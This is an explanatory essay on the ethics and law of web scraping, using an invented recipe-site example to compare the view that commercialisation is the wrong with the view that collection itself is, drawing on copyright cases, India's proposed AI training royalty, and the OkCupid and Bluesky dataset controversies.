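# Personal Use of Scraped Content and Commercial Products Built on It

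## What scraping is, and how a private copy differs from a product

Web scraping means using a program to copy content or data from web pages. Search engines, price comparison sites, reporters who work through court records, social scientists and companies that train AI models all depend on it. Private individuals scrape too, often with a few lines of code. Many people think it is acceptable to scrape pages for personal use but wrong to sell a product built on them. Others would draw the line elsewhere or not draw one. The question is hard partly because a private copy and a product differ in several ways besides money.

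Scraping is nearly as old as the web. *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the World Wide Web Wanderer, an MIT program that in 1993 followed links from page to page to measure how fast the web was growing. Businesses soon scraped one another. Microsoft copied Google's search results to improve its own search engine, Bing, and when Google caught it, a Microsoft vice president replied that "everyone does this". Some definitions of scraping include commerce. *Anatomy of web data scraping* (Pagallo and Ciani Sciolla, 2023) describes it as extracting data to present it as useful information, "especially for commercial purposes". Brown and colleagues count any automated collection of data meant for display on a web page or app. Their wider definition is better suited to a moral question about commerce, because the narrower one builds part of the answer into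 the term.

### How a scraper works

A web page travels as HTML, a text code from which the browser draws what the reader sees. To open a page, the browser sends a request to the page's address, and the website's server sends back the code. A scraper sends the same kind of request and gets the same code, as Ang, in *The Web Scraper’s World of Copyright Exceptions and Contractual Overrides*, explains, and then copies the parts that its programmer has chosen. On a recipe site the work would go like this:

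1. The program requests the page of one recipe.
2. It finds the title, the ingredients and the method in the code and drops the rest.
3. It stores them as a row in a spreadsheet or database.
4. It takes the next address, from a list or from a link on the page, pauses, and starts again.

Scraping differs from reading in its repetition. With a pause of 30 seconds between requests, 40 recipes take 20 minutes and 5,000 take nearly 42 hours. Skipping the pause makes the job much faster but puts more load on the website's server. Monash Data Fluency's *Legal and Ethical Considerations*, a lesson for university researchers, warns that a server busy with one visitor's requests is not serving anyone else, and that too many requests in a short time can crash it.

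Ang separates this copying from whatever the programmer does next. Raw page code is of little use until someone turns it into a meal plan, a search index or a set of statistics. The separation also matters for ethics, because a person can object to the copying, to the later use, or to both.

### How website owners set limits

The oldest device is robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors may fetch. Martijn Koster devised it in 1994. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, is the version that became a formal standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules. The site's owner puts the file at a fixed address on the site. In it, the owner names a crawler (a program that follows links), or uses an asterisk for all crawlers, and lists the parts of the site that it may or may not visit.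 If two lines conflict, the more specific one applies. If the site has no such file, a crawler may fetch everything.

Koster and colleagues write that crawlers "are requested to honor" these rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". Many programs ignore the request. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied 130 self-declared bots on 36 websites of their own institution over 40 days. On one busy site they put up three increasingly strict versions of the file, each for two weeks. Compliance fell as the rules tightened, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. Some of the apparent violators were impostors using another bot's name. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises earlier studies, including two with milder findings: one found moderate compliance by AI bots, and the other found that the major AI crawlers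 generally respect the file.

A more basic shortcoming of robots.txt is that it cannot distinguish private from commercial use. An owner can block a named crawler from part of a site, but the standard has no way to specify the purpose of a visit. *terms.txt* (2026) describes the file as a preference signal made to serve as a licensing system. Owners have nonetheless relied on it. According to the same paper, between April 2023 and April 2024 the share of text restricted from AI crawlers rose from almost zero to more than 5 percent in the collections it discusses, and to more than a quarter for text from the most actively maintained sites.

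*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft IETF standard, proposes labels for three purposes: AI training, other use by generative AI, and search. It has no label for commercial use. The working group has not agreed on the text, and anyone who receives a label is free to ignore it. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced similar controls for websites whose traffic the company handles. Owners can use them to stay visible in search while refusing AI training. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has made refusing AI training the default for sites funded by advertising.

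A website owner can write the distinction into its terms of service, the conditions it sets for using the site. Pagallo and Ciani Sciolla report that Ryanair's terms allowed scraping only for non-commercial purposes, which shut out travel agencies that wanted to resell its flights. Such terms may not bind a scraper, however. Clicking "I agree" usually makes a contract, but a program can fetch an open page without clicking anything. Courts in France, Spain and Italy found that travel sites had never consented to Ryanair's terms, while Ireland's High Court held a German agency to them because the link to the terms was plainly visible.

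Owners who want more than a request or a contract use technical blocks. They can put pages behind a password, refuse traffic from a particular internet address, or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Kim and colleagues note that scrapers change addresses and that recent AI solves the puzzles easily. A block also treats a hobbyist's script and a company's the same way if both behave alike.

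### The law in brief

Copyright protects expression but not facts or methods. For recipes, the U.S. Copyright Office explains in *Works Not Protected by Copyright* that nobody can own a bare list of ingredients or a simple set of directions. The Office would refuse to register, for example, a Caesar dressing recipe with eleven ingredients and three short instructions. Copyright can protect a photograph or a creative explanation of how or why to cook the dish. According to an older leaflet from the Office, it may also protect a combination of recipes, as in a cookbook, which could matter to someone who copies a whole site.

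Where material is protected, US law still allows some copying without permission under the rule of fair use. A court weighs four factors, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use* explains in plain words:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it adds something new.
2. The nature of the work: copying a novel is harder to defend than copying a news item.
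3. The amount taken, judged by its importance as well as its length.
4. The effect on the market for the original, such as lost sales.

Only the first fair use factor explicitly mentions commercial purpose. The House committee report printed with the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights* calls it "not conclusive" and says it should be weighed along with the other factors. A use can therefore be fair or unfair whether or not the copy is sold.

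In the European Union, data protection law covers personal data, meaning information that identifies someone directly or indirectly, regardless of who wrote it and even when anyone can read it online. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, applied this law to AI companies in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft open for comment until 30 October 2026. The board writes that posting personal details on an open page does not amount to consent to scraping, and neither does the lack of a robots.txt file. A company will more often rely on legitimate interest, a ground for using personal data without consent, which requires it to balance its own interest against the rights of the people concerned.

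The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption?*, a person loses this exemption if she uses the data in connection with a professional or commercial activity, or if she makes the data public. The second limit goes back to the EU Court of Justice's Lindqvist ruling of 2003. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 6 November 2003, C-101/01, Lindqvist*, the exemption does not cover anyone who discloses personal data online to an indefinite number of people, even if she earns nothing by it.

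### An invented example: the recipe ladder

A hypothetical recipe site has 5,000 recipes and earns its money from advertising. Each page carries a list of ingredients, a short method, a few paragraphs by a named home cook, a photograph, and comments that readers sign with their names. Anyone can open the pages without an account. The terms of service allow personal, non-commercial use.

- (a) A reader scrapes the ingredients and methods of 40 recipes for her own meal plan and deletes the file after a month.
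- (b) She shares the file with a few friends.
- (c) She scrapes all 5,000 pages whole and posts them as a free dataset.
- (d) She builds a free app on the recipes, with the cooks' names attached. It carries advertisements and has 50,000 users.
- (e) She replaces the advertisements with a subscription.
- (f) A company scrapes the site and trains an AI model on the recipes.

Seven things change between the first step and the last.

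| | (a) Own plan | (b) Friends | (c) Free dataset | (d) App with ads | (e) Subscription | (f) AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who copies | One reader | Same reader | Same reader | Same reader | Same reader | A company |
| How much | 40 recipes | 40 recipes | All 5,000 | All 5,000 | All 5,000 | All 5,000, with many other sites |
| How long it is kept | One month | As long as a friend keeps it | Indefinitely | While the app runs | While the app runs | In some form, while the model exists |
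| Who else receives it | Nobody | A few friends | Anyone | 50,000 users | Subscribers | The model's users, through its answers |
| Does it replace the source? | Hardly | Hardly | It could | Yes, for many users | Yes, for subscribers | Depends on what users ask of it |
| Is money made? | No | No | No | Yes, from advertisers | Yes, from users | Usually |
| Is personal data involved? | No | No | Yes, cooks and commenters | Yes, cooks | Yes, cooks | Yes, unless the company filters it out |

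The biggest jump is between (b) and (c), though neither involves money. The reader goes from sharing 40 recipes with friends, whom she could ask to delete the file, to sharing all the recipes with the whole world in a file that nobody can take back. The file now includes people's names too. Case (d) is the first that involves money, and also the first in which people use the new product instead of the source to a serious extent. Someone who feels that (d) is wrong may therefore not know which of the two is bothering her.

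The subscription version (e) is more plainly a case of selling than the free app (d), but it may harm the recipe site less. If one user in twenty agrees to pay, the subscription version reaches 2,500 people instead of 50,000, so the site probably loses fewer visits to it than to the free app.

At (f), a company replaces the individual for the first time and uses the copy to train a model. The model's users do not receive a file of recipes, though the model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them. Deletion also gets harder because, as the EDPB points out, personal data is not easy to remove from a trained model.

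Other combinations are possible. The reader at (a) could print her meal plan and sell it to a neighbour for five dollars, which would make her money but change almost nothing else. Or she could copy all 5,000 recipes, enough material for a product, and never show them to anyone.

Different legal rules draw the line at different steps of the ladder. The household exemption ends at (c), with publication. The site's terms prohibit (e), and also (d) if advertising makes a use commercial, which is open to dispute. Under US copyright law, a paid app that gave only ingredients and plain directions might infringe less than the free dataset, which includes photographs and the cooks' own prose. Many countries also exempt text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data, from copyright claims. Ang notes that gathering works into a database without analysing them is a standard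 example of what these exemptions don't cover, so where they extend to businesses, (c) can be harder to defend than (f). The practical advice in the Monash lesson divides the cases differently again. It says that basic care is probably enough for people who scrape for themselves, that trouble is more likely when they share what they have copied, and that both large-scale researchers and businesses should consult a lawyer.

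Two people could agree on every entry in the table and still judge the six cases differently, because they disagree about which change matters morally. It could be that someone starts making money, that the content is copied at all, or that the source is harmed. For pages that anyone can open, it could be none of these.

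## The view that commercialisation is the line

The most familiar view is that a person may copy public pages for her own use and does wrong only at commercialisation, when she offers the material, or something made from it, to others for gain. On the recipe ladder, this view puts the line between the free dataset (c) and the app with advertisements (d).

People who hold this view may be objecting to either of two things. Some think nobody should sell what they have taken from other people's pages, while others object only to the seller keeping all the money. If the maker of the subscription app (e) sent the recipe site a fair share of her income but never asked permission, the second group would be satisfied and the first would still object to the sale.

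### Scraping lessons and site terms

University courses teach a rough version of this view. The Carpentries' lesson *Ethics and Legality of Web Scraping*, updated in January 2026, teaches students that they may generally reuse public content unless they intend to pass it off as their own, copy it word for word or make money from it. The library at the University of California, Santa Barbara, uses the same sentence in its lesson. Both lessons draw on the same older course material, so they represent one widespread opinion rather than two independent ones.

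Money is only one of the limits in these lessons. Both also warn against sharing, as the Monash lesson does. A student who followed them would stop before the free dataset (c) because it republishes whole pages, even though the project has earned no money by that point. The sentence also oversimplifies the four-factor test for fair use.

Some website owners write the distinction into their terms, and the New York Times also puts it at the top of its robots.txt file. In comments meant for human readers, which programs skip, the Times says its content is for their "personal, non-commercial use". It also forbids automated scraping without written permission, so a reader may save an article by hand but may not use a script to fetch it, even for herself, unless she has that permission. Ryanair's terms came closer to the popular view because they allowed non-commercial scraping.

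### Reaping where another has sown

The classic legal statement of the view comes from *International News Service v. Associated Press*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1918. The Associated Press (AP) gathered news from around the world for its member newspapers. Its rival, International News Service (INS), belonged to William Randolph Hearst, and the British and French governments had barred it from their cables during the First World War. INS staff read AP's reports on public bulletin boards and in early editions on the East Coast, then telegraphed the news to their own customers. Because of the time difference, INS's customers in the West could print the news as early as AP's members there, and sometimes earlier.

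Copyright was little help to AP because it does not cover facts. Justice Mahlon Pitney instead ruled for the agency on the ground that INS was trying "to reap where it has not sown". Someone who buys a newspaper may spread its contents "gratuitously", he wrote, but sending out the same news "for commercial use, in competition with complainant" was a very different matter. He held that AP had "quasi property" in published news that it could assert against a competitor but not against the reading public.

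Much like a commercial scraper, INS took unprotected facts from places where anyone could read them and sold them on. Pitney's contrast gives a clear answer at both ends of the ladder. The reader with her meal plan (a) is in the position of the newspaper buyer, and the subscription app (e) is in the position of INS if it wins over the recipe site's visitors. The free dataset (c) is harder, because Pitney distinguished readers from competitors, and someone can compete without charging. He accepted free passing-on only if it did not unreasonably interfere with AP's business, and a file of all 5,000 recipes might interfere a good deal with the recipe site's. A meal plan sold to a neighbour for five dollars, on the other hand, is commercial but competes with nobody.

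The metaphor of sowing and reaping also doesn't by itself distinguish the reader from the app maker, since both reap what they did not sow. If the reader is innocent, it must be because the site published the recipes for readers like her. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting, pointed out that anyone who follows a pioneer into a new market profits from the pioneer's labour and expense, and that the law encourages people to do so. It can also be unclear who did the sowing. Home cooks wrote the recipes, but the site earns the advertising money, so a payment to the site could leave the cooks with nothing.

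This argument is mainly an objection to unpaid use. INS had contributed nothing to the cost of gathering the news. If it had paid a fair share, Pitney could not fairly have accused it of reaping where it had not sown. An app maker who paid the cooks and the site properly could answer the accusation in the same way.

The 1918 ruling rested on federal general common law and stopped being binding after *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), in which the Supreme Court held that no such law exists. Some states kept the doctrine, but in *National Basketball Association v. Motorola* (1997) a federal appeals court limited New York's version to time-sensitive information whose producer might stop gathering it if rivals could copy it freely. A ten-year-old recipe would not be protected under that test because it is not time-sensitive.

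### What people expect when they publish

Another argument starts from the publisher's expectations. Someone who puts a recipe on an open page expects people to read it and some of them to keep a copy, but she does not expect them to sell it. On this view, her consent to personal use does not extend to commercial use.

Fan fiction writers, who borrow characters from existing books, films and series, hold this expectation more openly than most. Many post on the Archive of Our Own, a free website run by the non-profit Organization for Transformative Works. The archive lets readers download stories as e-books, but its terms forbid commercial promotion. Fans founded the organisation in 2007, after a start-up, FanLib, tried to build a business on their stories. In December 2024 writers protested when WordStream, an audio service with paid subscriptions, posted stories copied from the archive,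 and WordStream took them down.

A case from the following spring fits the view less well. A user of Hugging Face, a site where AI developers share data and models, posted a dataset of about 12.6 million works copied from the archive. Writers protested again, and the organisation demanded its removal under copyright law. The dataset was free, which makes it a real example of (c). The protest supports a line at commercialisation only if the writers were thinking of companies that might later train on it. Some probably objected to AI, or to the loss of control, whether or not anyone made money.

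Fan writers may also oppose a paid app to protect themselves, as well as on principle. Their stories use other people's characters, and their claim to fair use rests partly on earning nothing from the work. A company that charges for the stories draws the attention of film studios and publishers.

A royalty would not satisfy many of these writers. They wrote for other fans as a gift, and some could not safely accept money for it. They object to the sale itself unless they have agreed to it. The New York Times, by contrast, expects businesses to ask and pay. Its terms forbid commercial use, but in 2025 it licensed its articles to Amazon for use in AI products.

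A publisher's expectations should bind other people only if readers share them or could reasonably accept them. In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), a publisher had printed a notice in a novel that no shop might sell it for less than one dollar. Macy's sold it for 89 cents, and the Supreme Court held that copyright gave the publisher no power to stop the store. A defender of the expectations argument can fairly answer that Macy's resold books it had bought, whereas a scraper makes new copies. But the case still shows that a publisher does not create a duty just by announcing a wish.

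In the recipe site example, the cooks' expectations depend more on the size of the audience than on money. They would expect (a) and probably not mind (b). Most would be surprised to find all their recipes, photographs and names in a public file (c), but they would hardly mind the neighbour buying a meal plan for five dollars.

### Copyright as a law about trade

US copyright began as a regulation of the book trade. The first federal copyright act, passed in 1790, gave authors the sole right to print, reprint, publish and sell their maps, charts and books. People could read a book, lend it or copy out a passage by hand without infringing copyright.

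Jessica Litman, a copyright scholar, argues in "Lawful Personal Use" (2007) that the law rewards authors so that other people will read, watch and listen, which makes this freedom part of the law's purpose rather than an oversight. She defines personal use as what an individual does for herself, her family or her close friends, and holds that much of it is lawful even where no written exception covers it. Her earlier book, *Digital Copyright* (2001), proposed replacing the owner's control over copies with a right of commercial exploitation. A person would then infringe by making money from someone else's work without permission, or by interfering on a large scale with the owner's chances of making money from it.

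In *Remix* (2008), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig explains how copyright law came to cover ordinary reading without anyone deciding that it should. The law regulates copies, and while reading a paper book makes none, a computer makes one each time it displays a page. Lessig would exempt amateurs who remix existing works from copyright but keep it for professionals who simply copy them. In one of his examples, a parent sets photographs of his child to a song by the Brazilian musician Gilberto Gil. Lessig thinks the parent should owe nothing, but that some compensation to Gil is appropriate when YouTube shows the video to the public.

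The reader's meal plan (a) and the file she shares with a few friends (b) fit Litman's definition almost exactly. The free dataset (c) does not, and it could count as large-scale interference under Litman's proposal. Lessig's example is relevant to the free app (d). Its users pay nothing, like the people who watch the parent's video, but its maker earns advertising money from the audience the recipes attract. If YouTube owes Gil something, the app's maker seems to owe the cooks something too.

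The right Litman proposes would let an owner refuse a sale, while Lessig, at least in the YouTube case, asks only for compensation. They can accept the same history and still disagree about whether payment is enough.

The history is better evidence that private use was allowed than that commercial use was wrong, because early copyright left businesses much freedom too. In *Stowe v. Thomas* (1853), a federal court in Pennsylvania let a publisher sell an unauthorised German translation of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* because it held that a translation was not a copy. The 1790 act also covered publishing whether or not the publisher charged. A printer who gave away a thousand copies of someone else's book would have infringed, and the maker of the free dataset is in much the same position.

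### Why private copying is hard to police

In the early 1960s GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, wanted sellers of tape recorders to record their customers' identities so it could find out who was copying music at home. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to require this in 1964. The court had already held that home taping could infringe copyright, but checking for it would have meant intruding into people's homes, which the German constitution protects. The following year parliament legalised private copying and made manufacturers of recording equipment pay a levy.

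The small sums at stake make the intrusion look worse. To collect a few cents for 40 recipes, the recipe site would have to identify the reader, find out what she had kept and send her a bill. A business that sells recipes has to advertise, so the site can find it with an ordinary search.

Unlike home taping, scraping can often be detected without going near anyone's home, because a website's server receives every request and its owner can spot a program that fetches 5,000 pages. But the owner cannot see whether the copies end up in a private folder or in a product under development. The privacy argument is therefore a better defence of keeping and using copies at home than of unlimited collection.

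The argument is also about enforcement, and something can be wrong without being worth policing, as with many small lies. The difficulty of checking is a reason to leave (a) and (b) alone, but the free dataset (c) is public and as easy to find as the app. The argument also gives no reason to think that a sale is wrong, whether or not the sources are paid.

### Paying out of income: India's proposal

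A seller earns income from the copied material, while the reader with a meal plan and the maker of the free dataset do not. Of the arguments for the view, only this one cleanly separates (c) from (d). Having that income means the seller can pay, but it doesn't by itself explain why the seller would owe anything. Philosophers have looked for an explanation in theories of exploitation and fair play. US courts ask a related question when they consider whether a user profited without paying the customary price.

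India has produced the clearest policy built on this idea. On 8 December 2025, its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) published *One Nation One License One Payment*, a working paper on generative AI and copyright. In it, a majority of the committee appointed by the department recommends a compulsory blanket licence. AI developers could train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully, and owners could not refuse. Developers would pay royalties once they commercialised the resulting system.

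The scheme would work as follows:

1. A developer trains its system and pays nothing at that stage. It may not break through a paywall or a technical lock to get the material.
2. When the system starts to earn money, the developer owes a fixed percentage of its gross worldwide revenue from that system, excluding taxes, every year.
3. A committee appointed by the government sets the percentage and reviews it every three years. Developers and copyright owners can challenge it in court.
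4. A new non-profit body formed by associations of rightsholders, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, collects the money.
5. The collective divides it among types of work, such as text, music and film, according to how much of each the developer reports having used. Member organisations then pay the creators who have registered their works.

The committee chose a flat rate because no known method can measure how much a single work contributes to a complex AI model. It based payment on revenue so that start-ups would owe nothing before they had customers. If a developer sells its system to another company without commercialising it directly, the buyer takes over the duty to pay.

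DPIIT has not proposed a rate. Its precedent for charging a share of revenue is a case in which Indian radio stations had to pay music owners 2 percent of their advertising income. At that rate, an AI company with 10 billion rupees in revenue from its model would owe 200 million rupees, even in a year when it made a loss. If half the training material was text, 100 million would go to written works. If that were split equally among 5 million registered works, each would receive 20 rupees, and a home cook who had never registered her recipes would get nothing.

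The royalty would also apply retroactively to companies that have already trained on copyrighted works and are earning money from the result. DPIIT presents this as a corrective, not a punishment, because newcomers would otherwise bear a cost that established firms had escaped. The requirement of lawful access would apply only from now on, and the courts would deal with earlier conduct under existing law.

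On the ladder, the proposal covers only the AI company (f), and it follows the commercialisation view almost exactly. The company may collect all 5,000 recipes, train on them and experiment for years without owing anything. If it gives the finished model away and earns no revenue from it, it still owes nothing, however many visitors the recipe site loses. Once it charges, it must pay, but payment is all it owes, and a cook who objects to the sale itself cannot refuse.

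### Objections to the proposal

Nasscom, India's technology industry association, was a member of the committee and dissented. It wanted a royalty-free exception for both commercial and non-commercial text and data mining. Owners of openly accessible pages could opt out through a machine-readable signal, and owners of restricted material could opt out by contract. The majority replied that small creators often do not know how to opt out and cannot tell whether anyone has respected their choice. Copyright owners had instead asked the committee for voluntary licences that they could refuse to grant.

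Arul George Scaria, a law professor in Bengaluru, objects that the committee never established that there was anything to license. A radio station that plays a song without permission plainly infringes copyright, and a compulsory licence solves that problem, but whether AI training infringes Indian copyright is unsettled. In *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (2026), Scaria concludes that the scheme is really a tax on AI developers. He does not rule out such a tax, but would want the proceeds shared more broadly. He expects the scheme as it stands to benefit large music labels and publishers and to bring individual artists little.

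Scaria also asks whether a developer has had "lawful access" to law articles if it trains on copies from a database whose terms allow downloads for personal purposes only. The working paper does not clearly answer this. The same question arises for the recipe site, whose terms allow only personal, non-commercial use. If such terms make access for training unlawful, many owners could avoid the compulsory licence by adding a similar sentence to their own terms. If they do not, the scheme overrides the most common way in which owners separate personal from commercial use, although the scheme relies on that distinction itself.

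The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation's *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from an Indian law school, add that revenue is not profit, and that a company's worldwide revenue has no rational connection with the harm to Indian authors. The first point weakens the idea that sellers can afford to pay, because a young AI company may have large revenue and larger losses. The second matters less if the royalty is meant as a share of the economic benefit that a developer gets from the works, and DPIIT describes it as tied to that benefit.

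Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) is more favourable. The organisation had itself proposed moving the charge from training to deployment. It objects that only copyright owners would be paid, although AI affects a much wider group. The commenters who sign their names under the recipes might be an example, because their remarks may help to train a model but few of them would think to register those remarks as literary works.

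### What has happened since

DPIIT extended its public consultation to 6 February 2026 (Storyboard18, *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6*, 2026). Before the government had acted on the proposal, the Delhi High Court addressed the underlying question in a case brought by the news agency ANI, which had sued OpenAI for training the models behind ChatGPT on its articles. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused to order a halt while the case continues. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call it the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright.

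Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the judge found, on a first view of the case, that OpenAI's training was fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use. He thought developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if training needed licences from many sources. That reasoning is a stronger argument against separate negotiations than against DPIIT's plan, under which developers would deal with a single collector. But if training is lawful without a licence, Scaria's objection becomes much stronger.

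The ruling also casts doubt on the idea that private use cannot be commercial. The judge relied on a section of the Copyright Act that covers fair dealing for several purposes, among them "private or personal use, including research". Before the ruling, the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation had argued that such use need not be non-commercial. A person may copy a textbook to learn a skill and later earn a living by it, and nobody thinks her copying becomes unlawful when she is paid. The centre suggested that training could be private in the same way, since the developer shows nobody the copies at that stage. If that is right, the same company can make a private copy and then a commercial product.

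ANI has appealed, arguing that the judge in effect applied American fair use instead of India's narrower rule. Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reported on 15 September that the court had asked OpenAI to respond. The DPIIT committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 on who owns what AI systems produce. In early October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had still not prepared it.

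## The view that collection is the line

A second view holds that the wrong occurs earlier, when someone copies a page or a person's details without permission. Selling the copy may make the wrong worse, but keeping it or giving it away does not excuse the copying.

People hold this view for two reasons. Some think the recipes belong to somebody, so a stranger should ask permission before copying them. Others are concerned about privacy, because the pages contain details that people shared with a particular audience in mind. The two arguments give different results on the recipe ladder. The reader who saves 40 recipes (a) may already need permission under the first argument. The privacy argument leaves her free to copy ingredients and methods, and it first applies to the free dataset (c), because that is the first step that includes the names of cooks and commenters.

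### Permission

In "Beyond the Harm Principle" (2006), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into a house while the owner is out, naps in the bed on his own sheets, and leaves everything as he found it. The owner loses nothing and may never find out. Ripstein thinks the stranger has still wronged him, because the owner is entitled to decide who uses the house. A scraper who copies all 5,000 recipes into a private folder may likewise cause the site no loss, but according to the permission argument, she has made a decision that belonged to the site's owner.

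The comparison is imperfect because the owner keeps his house shut, whereas the recipe site sends its pages to anyone who requests them and still has them afterwards. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that the site opened its pages for reading but not for copying by machine. The usual evidence is the site's terms of service and robots.txt, so much of the argument depends on how accurately these reflect what the site's operators want.

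It is also unclear whose permission the scraper needs, since the cooks wrote the recipes but the site sets the terms. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), the American law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog observe that the people whose data is scraped neither control robots.txt nor write the terms of service. They also rarely appear in the lawsuits, which are mostly between companies. A site can give permission without asking its users. In 2023, for example, Reddit began charging for the channel through which outside programs collect its users' posts. A company that pays has Reddit's permission, even if it has asked none of the people who wrote the posts. Solove and Hartzog doubt that asking the users would help much, because people click "accept" without understanding what they have agreed to.

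### Privacy on an open page

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that every setting in which people share information, such as a clinic or a friendship, has its own norms. Gathering or spreading information in breach of those norms violates a person's privacy, whether in public or in private. This test can therefore protect details that someone has posted where anyone can read them, which a test based only on secrecy would not. Nissenbaum borrowed from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that advantages in one sphere of life, such as wealth, should not bring power in another, such as politics.

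In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, Zimmer (2005) describes the two kinds of norms. Norms of appropriateness concern what people share in a setting. For example, a patient tells a doctor about her physical condition but not her salary. Norms of distribution concern where the information may go next. A doctor may pass a patient's test results to a specialist but not her employer.

In a later paper, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the condition on which it passes. Suppose a woman comments under her own name on the recipe site that she has baked a certain bread every week since her coeliac diagnosis. She is the sender and the subject, other home cooks are the recipients, and the information is about her health. The condition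 is loose, but she can expect people to come across the comment while looking at the recipe. Copying the comment into a file of all 5,000 pages changes the flow, even though her words stay the same, because the recipient is now whoever analyses the file, and that might be an insurer.

Contextual integrity does not put the line exactly at collection. A reader who saves the recipe with the comments attached probably breaks no norm, because cooks have always kept recipes with other people's notes on them. Nissenbaum also accepts in *Privacy in Context* (2010) that a new flow of information can be legitimate if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. If cooks share their recipes on the understanding that nobody will sell them, a sale breaks that norm, so a defender of the commercialisation view could use the same theory.

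The usual reply to such worries is that the information was already public. Zimmer (2010), in *But the data is already public*, examined the case of researchers who made this argument after releasing data in 2008 from the Facebook profiles of an entire year group at an American university. They tried to hide the university's identity, but Zimmer worked out from their published description that it was Harvard. Parry, in *Harvard’s Privacy Meltdown*, reports that the team collected information on the same students over four years and valued it as "a complete social universe". The team apparently used Harvard students to download the profiles, some of which may have been visible only within Harvard's Facebook network. If so, those profiles were not public when the researchers took the data.

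Solove and Hartzog make the broadest case against collection. Privacy laws around the world draw on a common set of principles. An early American version appeared in 1973, and the OECD expanded it in 1980. Among other things, an organisation should state its purpose before it collects personal data, take no more than it needs, and let people see and delete what it holds. Solove and Hartzog conclude that scraping violates all eight principles they examine. For instance, if the woman with coeliac disease deletes her comment from the recipe site, she has no way to delete the copies held by scrapers she has never heard of.

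The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has argued that scraping merely automates what a visitor could do by hand. Solove and Hartzog reply that the scale is so much larger that it makes scraping different in kind. Clearview AI, a company that sells face recognition to the police, scraped more than three billion photographs, which nobody could have gathered by hand. Solove and Hartzog also rely on a 1989 US Supreme Court decision. Reporters had asked the FBI for its compiled file of a person's criminal record, and the Court ruled against them, although the separate entries were public in courthouses and police stations around the country.

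They would draw the line at collection because it is often easier to stop someone from scraping than to control what happens to the data later. Yet they reject a ban, because search engines, journalists and researchers all need to scrape. They would allow mass scraping of personal data only when it serves the public interest, with benefits to society that outweigh the risks and are at least in proportion to what the scraper gains. The scraper may make a profit, so a commercial search engine could pass this test, while a free dataset of recipe comments could fail if it had no clear public benefit. The test concerns the purpose of the scraping, and the scraper has to pass it before she starts.

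### Two free datasets

In May 2016 two Danish researchers, Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Daugbjerg Bjerrekær, posted a free dataset of almost 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. According to Privacy International's *Researchers release a dataset of 70,000 users' OkCupid profiles*, it contained usernames, ages, gender, religion, personality traits and answers to the questions OkCupid uses to find matches. The researchers had not asked the site or its users for permission. Their stated aim, according to the University of Edinburgh's *CSAI* (2025), a tutorial for students, was to study how cognitive ability relates to religious belief and political interest.

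Fortune (2016) reported that the researchers had collected the profiles between November 2014 and March 2015. When a critic on Twitter asked about anonymising them, Kirkegaard answered, "No. Data is already public." That was only partly true. A Google search could turn up photographs, ages and sexual orientation, but to see one another's answers to some 2,600 questions, users had to log in and answer the same questions themselves. In Nissenbaum's terms, users shared those answers on condition of an exchange, and readers of the dataset gave nothing in return.

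Oliver Keyes, a researcher whose blog post BioEdge quotes, first complained that Kirkegaard "never asked anyone". But the dataset was taken down because of copyright, not the users' privacy. Retraction Watch's *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016) reports that the site hosting it removed it after OkCupid filed a complaint. The people in the dataset had to hope that the company would use a quick legal remedy available for its own interests.

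The second case came in late November 2024, when Daniel van Strien, who worked at Hugging Face, posted a dataset of one million public posts from the social network Bluesky for machine learning research. He did not need to scrape any pages, because Bluesky offers a live stream of its users' posts that any program may read. The dataset included account identifiers, so readers could trace posts to their authors. After Bluesky users responded angrily, he took it down, apologised, and wrote that he had violated principles of transparency and consent. Other people then posted larger collections, including one of two million posts. Many users objected even though Bluesky permitted the collection, so the case is a difficulty for the view that a site's permission is enough.

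Both datasets were free, so a lack of profit clearly did not make them acceptable to the people whose data they contained. Some Bluesky users may have been thinking of the AI companies that could train on their posts, but that explanation does not fit OkCupid. The two cases are weaker evidence that the wrong was in collecting the data. Kirkegaard's team stopped collecting in March 2015, and the protests came fourteen months later, when it published. A defender of the view can reply that people cannot protest copying they don't know about. Still, an objection only to *publishing* personal data would explain both protests equally well.

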